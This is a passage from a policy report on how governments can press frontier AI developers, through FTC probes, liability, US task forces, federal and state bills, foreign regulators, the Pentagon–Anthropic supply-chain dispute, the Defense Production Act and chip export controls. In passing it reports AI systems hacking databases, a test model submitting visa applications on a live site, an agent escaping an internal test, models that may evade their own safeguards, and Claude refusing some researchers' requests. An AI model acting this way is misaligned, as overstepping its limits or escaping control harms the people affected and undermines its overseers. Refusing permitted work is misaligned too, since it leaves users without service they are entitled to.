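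The FTC disclosed its investigation on 30 September 2026. It had reportedly been under way for months and covered OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. According to a source cited in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, these covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as security incidents. Marketing materials would show what the companies had promised, which the FTC needs to know for a deception case.

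On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the investigation also includes METR, an independent research group that both companies used to analyse incidents. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law or given a date for the testimony. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that logs showed the AI systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, developers will find it harder to avoid blame by calling their agents autonomous.

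In its application to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list many risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to lose. It does show that an investigation can burden a company before any court has ruled.

States can bring similar cases. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection laws. They allege that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

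People and companies harmed by an AI system can also sue for damages. In most cases they would have to show negligence, meaning the developer knew or should have known about the danger and failed to take reasonable care. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, suggests that legislatures could instead impose strict liability, as the law does for some dangerous activities such as operating a nuclear power plant. A developer would then have to pay for the harm its system caused even if it had taken every precaution.

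Scholars disagree about how much existing law can do. Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), argues that AI companies are using warnings of catastrophe to escape existing law. By her account, they want a special regulator, immunity from laws against collusion and an override of state law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also favours liability but thinks the law needs three changes first. Even DT Next accepts in its editorial that courts move slowly and that liability is an incomplete answer. The threat of damages can make a developer more careful about harms it can afford to pay for, but it does much less to deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

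### The Super Intelligence Force and liability

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump created on 4 October 2026. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to send the president recommendations. Its tasks include considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

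The Super Intelligence Force began by threatening developers. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

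The demand had little law behind it. At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the Force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting incidents. A day later, three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents, but Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the practices are voluntary. Clayton then described mandatory reporting as something the Force was still considering, but he was firmer about liability. On products that hack websites, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

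In November the Force turned from threats to incentives, as its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that they would share more information. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, presents this as a way to encourage AI companies to report incidents. But Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as relief for companies after AI-driven attacks had overwhelmed their defences.

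Protecting the victim of an attack from punishment does not weaken the case against the developer whose system carried it out, whereas protecting the developer may produce more reports but also reduces the penalty for causing an incident. A government that wants both the reports and the penalty could protect a company from punishment for what it reports promptly, while leaving it liable for the damage and for anything it conceals.

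The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI and act as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force. On 3 December the department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasises limits on what systems may do without approval, continuous monitoring and independent testing. The guidance creates no new offence, but prosecutors consider compliance when they decide how to treat suspected misconduct, so developers have a reason to adopt these practices before anyone accuses them of a crime.

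### Federal bills and the fight over state law

Developers prefer a single set of federal rules, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from writing their own. Congress can override state laws, but it has refused to do so broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The president then tried to act without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the threat depends on winning in court or on how badly a state wants the money. The laws in California and New York remain on the books.

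Political pressure has worked better against a bill that had not yet passed. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

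In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a federal framework that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

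The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. That version limited what states could add but kept state rules that protect minors. Trahan's November rewrite would allow stricter state laws and, according to Lau and colleagues, expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

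Obernolte has not agreed to these changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She has not released the full text. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act will almost certainly have to be reintroduced in the next one.

Smaller measures may be more likely to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees possible bipartisan support for whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" for shutting systems down. He also thinks Congress could require developers to secure their models against theft before training more powerful ones.

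At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting state rules could burden small businesses most and lead some services to leave strict states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These positions are compatible in principle, because a federal law could be both strong and uniform, but states have little reason to give up their powers before they see its text. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, goes further and argues that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

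### Developers based abroad

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate at home. Australia is conducting an inquiry into OpenAI, and its government is among those whose databases AI programs hacked or tried to hack, according to DT Next. An inquiry can establish what happened and embarrass the company. But to compel a foreign developer to change its conduct, a government needs a law that applies to the company and something it can take away, such as a local business, a public contract or access to customers.

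Access to customers is the most widely available of these sources of leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil to join with EU members. The countries would open their combined markets only to developers that accept testing before deployment and independent audits, and would share test facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to prepare a common agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

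Developers may respond to regulation by withholding their products. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Withholding a product hurts local users and businesses, who may then blame their government. It can also leave the government knowing less about the model and with no influence over its use elsewhere.

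In 2023, however, Italy won changes from OpenAI on its own. Its privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. About four weeks later the service returned with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training. Those changes were cheap, and other European regulators might have made similar demands, so the case doesn't show that a single country could impose expensive safety tests.

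Acting together helps countries most if they agree on a single test. The hypothetical developer described earlier would leave a market worth $240 million a year in profit rather than pay $400 million to comply with its rules. Three such markets are worth $720 million a year together, so the developer should stay if all three countries accept the same $400 million test. If each country demands its own test, the total cost rises to $1.2 billion and the developer should leave all three. Coalition members therefore have to accept one another's test results, so they must trust a common laboratory or auditor. They must also hold together when a developer offers one member early access in return for leaving the coalition.

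### China's filing system and industry alliances

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, companies do this before launch. The developer tests its own model and submits the results, and officials can ask for changes or keep the service off the market. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, can have it blocked.

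A technical standard issued in February 2024 shows how detailed this control can be. The developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Many of the tests concern political content, so a model can pass without being shown to be safe from misuse in a cyber attack.

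The state also organises the industry. Several ministries guided the founding of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in 2017, and a research institute under the industry ministry runs its secretariat. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that the alliance had drawn up. Much as Western developers had done, they promised measures including setting up safety teams and having people try to make their models misbehave. Because Chinese companies need the state's permission to launch new services, officials have leverage over those that break their promises that the White House lacks over the companies that signed the Accord.

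Even so, China's rules share a weakness with the EU's. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it there. An agent that escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, would have done its damage before the developer was required to file anything. A government that wants to prevent such incidents by law has to regulate how developers train and test their models, as well as what they release.

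## Using security powers and government contracts

In 2026, the US government used its purchasing power and its security powers against Anthropic in a dispute over how the armed forces could use Claude. The government was trying to remove Anthropic's restrictions, but an official who wanted stricter safety practices would be using the same powers and facing the same courts.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

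American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

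That autumn the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

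Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

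Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company under two statutes. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said that he thought they were "very close".

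A threat gives a government leverage only if the company believes it can avoid the penalty by complying. The government gave companies less reason to believe this when it acted against Anthropic before its own deadline, and again when it said in court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, took that statement to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms.

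### Why two courts reached different answers

Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
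| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed a refusal of contract terms |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it had no notice beforehand | Yes, it could contest the decision afterwards |
| Outcome | Designation and related agency actions blocked | Exclusion from the department's supply chain upheld |

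In 2010, when Congress was worried about foreign attacks through imported technology, it passed the provision that became § 3252. It covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as a power against covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms, and she found no reason to think it would then sabotage its own product.

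The other statute, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, defines the risk more broadly. Mondaq explains that it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests is manipulating it.

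The judges could therefore disagree about the designations without disagreeing about Anthropic's motives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that the 2018 law also required malicious intent and that the government therefore could not use it against Anthropic either.

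The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had since confirmed that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the secretary's concern was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It found these incidents sufficient to justify a fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a mission.

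Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed most sharply over retaliation. Lin relied heavily on timing. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance. Nobody in the government raised a supply-chain risk until the argument became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. In a memo, the department complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit saw a contract dispute in which the department excluded a supplier for refusing a term the department considered essential.

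The government's best argument is that a commander can't depend on a system whose maker decides which lawful missions it will support. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports the Pentagon's position. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, but the argument doesn't require a hidden "kill switch". A model can still refuse an order because of how its developer trained it. However, the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it, and Lin saw no evidence that this testing was inadequate.

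Anthropic's best argument is that the government had a milder remedy, which was to stop buying Claude. The 2018 law requires the government to consider less restrictive measures before excluding a supplier. The government replied in the California case that ending its own purchases would leave Claude in its subcontractors' products. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules appear to deal with risky subcontractors too, and that the department's memo never mentioned the problem. Anthropic also warns that if motive is irrelevant, the law could apply to any contractor whose product has limits the government dislikes.

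Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The appeals court's reading stands for now, so an official can treat the 2018 law as the stronger of the two powers but should not assume it will remain so.

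### How much pressure the designation created

The contract itself gave the government very little leverage. Anthropic's revenue run rate, its current revenue projected over a year, was $14 billion in February 2026. The entire $200 million would have been about 1.4% of that if the department had paid it in one year, or 0.7% a year if it had spread the payments evenly over the two years of the agreement.

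The government could do far more damage through Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's maximum value. This is a litigant's estimate and assumes that all of the measures survived, but contractors' behaviour suggests that the threat was real. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

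Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic and also sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest customers.

But the most damaging part of the threat, a ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, had the least legal support. The government conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose the ban, and it did not defend it. Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, four weeks after Hegseth announced them. By then many contractors were already reconsidering their use of Claude, since a company that depends on military contracts may not wait for a court to rule on a threat before acting on it.

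The designation that survived is much narrower. Mondaq advises contractors that they need to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Even then, the prohibition covers only work on that contract. A defence company that stopped using Claude to design a missile part for the Pentagon could still use it in an unrelated commercial business, though it should be ready to show that the two are separate. By mid-October the department had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the designation broadly, according to Steptoe.

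Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, less than eight weeks after the appeals court ruled against it. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on computing at an annual rate almost three times its February revenue run rate. Investors may be paying for much of that, so the spending is only indirect evidence about sales, but it is hard to reconcile with the fear that the measures would cripple the company. A business growing this fast can lose billions in sales and keep expanding, so it is hard to punish by withholding customers.

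### What the government and the developers gained

The department got most of what it wanted before it made any threats, when Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. The government's later threats and punishment did not change Anthropic's position on those two. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said that it did not do so for war or supply-chain activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

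Dependence on Claude also made the punishment hard to carry out. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In July a government lawyer told Lin that the department expected to finish removing Claude by 30 September, while some other agencies were still experimenting with Anthropic's tools (FedScoop's *Record 'has gotten worse for the government' in Anthropic dispute, judge says*). Officials were also discussing how to use Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws. Lin treated this as evidence that the government did not really see the company as a saboteur.

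OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

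That list looks very similar to the restrictions the government punished Anthropic for. If OpenAI's limits forbid some lawful uses, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. But the limits may only repeat what the law already forbids, in which case OpenAI gave up the point Anthropic was defending. Amodei took the second view in an internal memo that later leaked, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

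Who decides on exceptions may have mattered as much as the wording of the restrictions. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. A military buyer could accept a fixed limit on what a product may do but still refuse to ask a supplier for permission during an operation. A developer that wants to keep such limits could therefore offer an exceptions process that the government runs and outsiders can later review.

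The dispute may also affect how other developers negotiate. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief from 17 former officials, who argue that companies will be less willing to set safeguards if doing so can lead to a designation. Their concern about the incentive is reasonable, although OpenAI's published limits suggest that the designation did not deter every developer from making its safeguards public.

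Punishing an AI developer in a way that seems arbitrary can give its competitors a reason to support it. After the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Microsoft and several industry groups backed the company in court, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed in support, in a personal capacity. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

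The administration got a quicker result from Anthropic in June, when it used export controls to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying the models might get around their own security restrictions. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the two sides agreed on guardrails within weeks and the government lifted the export controls. Fixing a security weakness is probably easier for a developer to accept than giving up a principle it has defended in public.

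### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. A company that deliberately disobeys can be fined only $10,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer, but individuals can go to prison for up to a year and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

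How well the Act would work against an AI developer depends on what the government demands:

- **Faster delivery of an existing model.** This is close to the Act's normal use. The government could ask a developer to serve the military before its commercial customers when computing power is short.
- **An existing model without its usage restrictions.** Hegseth threatened this. The Act's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, so Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms. The government could have replied that a supplier can't use its terms to defeat an order needed for defence.
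- **A retrained model that no longer refuses certain tasks.** This is the most doubtful use. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a developer could call a retrained model a new product. It could add that the government was forcing it to express views it rejects, in breach of the First Amendment.

Anthropic's case could have tested the second of these demands, but the government chose the designations instead. Removing two sentences from a contract would have been easy, but if Claude had then refused a task, the government would also have needed the power to order retraining.

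The Act also lets the government demand information, which may be more useful for safety. President Biden's October 2023 executive order relied on the Act to require developers to report on the training, security and safety tests of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act allowed it. A demand for test results is easier to defend than a demand to retrain a model, because the developer can comply without changing its product. The Act can also protect some voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust law, which makes it useful to industry bodies.

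Most of the compulsory powers expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, and Hegseth's threat five months later depended on the powers still being in force. An official should confirm that they are in force before threatening to use them, because the developer's lawyers will check.

### Setting conditions for every supplier

A government can avoid many of these legal problems by setting the same condition for all its suppliers before they bid. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the D.C. Circuit held that it could exclude a vendor for refusing its terms. A company also has a harder time claiming that officials are punishing it for criticism if its competitors face the same rule.

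Hegseth's January instruction was a condition of this kind, since it applied to every contract for AI services. The problem began when the department not only refused to buy from Anthropic but also tried to damage its business with others.

Civilian agencies also set general conditions. A July 2025 executive order required them to buy only language models that meet two standards, which it called truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Contracts must make the supplier pay for removing its model if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke those standards. Federal purchasing guidance also restricts suppliers from using non-public government data to train their commercial models without permission. These conditions show that the government can add demands to contracts without waiting for Congress, though none of them requires a developer to test for catastrophic risks.

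The rules on excluded suppliers show how such conditions could reach further down the supply chain. According to Mondaq, a bidder must make a "reasonable inquiry" before stating that it will not use an excluded product. Once it has the contract, it must periodically check the government's list of exclusions and report any use of an excluded product that it discovers. An agency that wanted safer AI could similarly require contractors to use only models that an independent auditor has examined, and to report serious incidents involving them. Developers would then face the requirement from their business customers as well as from the government.

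The condition still has to cost the supplier less than the contract is worth to it. Suppose a safety test costs $20 million a year and a government contract brings in $100 million a year. A developer with a 30% profit margin earns $30 million from the contract, so it has reason to accept the test. At a 10% margin it earns only $10 million and has reason to turn the contract down. This comparison omits other benefits of government work, such as prestige and access to new customers. Several developers have sold their models to federal agencies at deep discounts, which suggests these benefits can matter a good deal.

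Here too, the government has more leverage when it has a second supplier. The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms because OpenAI was ready to sign. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to compel a company to cooperate. The government would face a similar choice if every developer refused a safety condition it wanted in its contracts.

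A purchasing condition binds a developer only while it wants the business, and may cover only the version that the government buys. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, already had different safeguards from the commercial one. To affect what the public uses, a contract would have to require testing of the underlying model and of every major version built from it. Congress could put some of these conditions into law. The Senate has a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA. It would turn a condition that one secretary can drop into a duty that lasts until Congress repeals it.

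## Working through chip makers, cloud providers and electricity supply

Every frontier developer needs chips, data centers and electricity, so a government can influence developers by placing demands on their suppliers. Unlike conditions in government contracts, these demands can affect developers that don't want the contracts. The United States has placed such demands on suppliers for years to keep advanced chips away from Chinese developers. It has much less experience using suppliers to change how American developers test and release their models.

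### When a supplier can enforce a rule

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit misconduct nor gain most from it, but who could prevent it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without the right to work. He set four conditions:

- The penalties that a government can realistically impose on the wrongdoer fail to deter serious misconduct.
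- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
- The gatekeeper can block the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Export controls are violated when a restricted company obtains computing power, whereas safety rules would be violated when a developer trains or releases a model without the tests the law requires.

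| Condition | Chip makers | Cloud providers | Electricity suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct penalties fail | Yes for developers abroad, partly for domestic ones | Yes for developers abroad, partly for domestic ones | Partly, since local law can reach the data centre's owner |
| Too little private incentive | Yes, every sale earns money | Yes, and some own shares in their customers | Yes, they have no stake in how safe a model is |
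| Can block reliably | New chips only | Only developers that rent | Mainly new sites that need the public grid |
| Can detect cheaply | The buyer, and sometimes the chip's location | The size and pattern of a job | The power a site draws |

The case for using a gatekeeper is strongest when the developer is foreign. An American court can seldom punish a company in China, but it can punish that company's American supplier. A government can fine a domestic developer directly. If the fine is too small to deter the developer, as California's is, the legislature could raise it, which may be simpler than recruiting cloud providers to enforce the same law.

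Whether a supplier can block a developer depends on how concentrated the supplier's market is. In cloud computing, Amazon holds about 29% of the market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, so a customer that loses one of them can try others. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, the site was back online with another host about five weeks later. A frontier developer would have more trouble replacing tens of thousands of chips than Parler had replacing its web servers, but it would also have far more money to spend on finding replacements.

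Nvidia is the dominant designer of AI chips, but Google and Amazon design their own, and Anthropic uses all three companies' chips. Nvidia could therefore slow Anthropic down by withholding chips, but not stop it. Chip packaging and chipmaking equipment have fewer suppliers. These suppliers are abroad, but US export rules cover some of their products made with American technology, while other governments mostly have to ask for cooperation.

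### Licences for chip exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists the chips powerful enough to need a licence. A company that wants to send one to a restricted buyer or country must apply, and the bureau can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Conditions let a government do more than allow or block a sale. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, the May 2025 agreements to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia came with strict security and reporting requirements.

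The penalties for suppliers are also better designed than those in state AI laws. The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, so the maximum penalty grows with the sale. If a company could make $60 million in profit on a forbidden $100 million shipment, a maximum fine of $200 million would make the sale not worthwhile once the company saw more than a 30% chance of paying it. The government can also take away a company's right to export, which would hurt a large chip maker far more than the fine.

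American policy on these licences has changed several times. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to manage how computing power spread around the world, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025, the Trump administration approved sales of some advanced chips to China. The bureau sent the White House a replacement rule in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) noted. These reversals give suppliers a reason to delay spending on compliance.

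The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with remote access, which means renting the use of a chip in someone else's data centre. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau may extend this list of countries and will take comments until 18 January 2027.

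The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low because the AI Diffusion Rule's licence exemption for small export orders would have allowed more than twice as much.

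The rule also makes violations easier for the government to detect. Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres about their customers, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't answer, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises suppliers and data centres that they may also need information about their customers' customers. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

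The new rule's main weakness is its legal authority. The bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. The law firm WilmerHale doubts whether the existing statute supports every part of the new rule.

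Three other bills are much closer to becoming law. Citing people familiar with the talks, Eastland reported on 4 December in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put them in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed this bill every year for half a century.

| Measure | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
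| Remote-access rule | Licences for large-scale renting by companies from restricted countries | In force |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Match Act | Pressure on allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, then US controls that apply abroad | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
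| Remote Access Security Act | Clear authority over rented computing power | Not passed |

Nvidia's conduct shows how a gatekeeper responds as a law becomes more likely. In 2025 it led successful lobbying to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. The measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million fighting it. An industry group that includes Nvidia had also argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. Democrats then won Congress, and allegations of Chinese espionage around the company, which Beijing rejects, made members of both parties more willing to act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes sponsors from both parties pressing for all three bills within days of the news.

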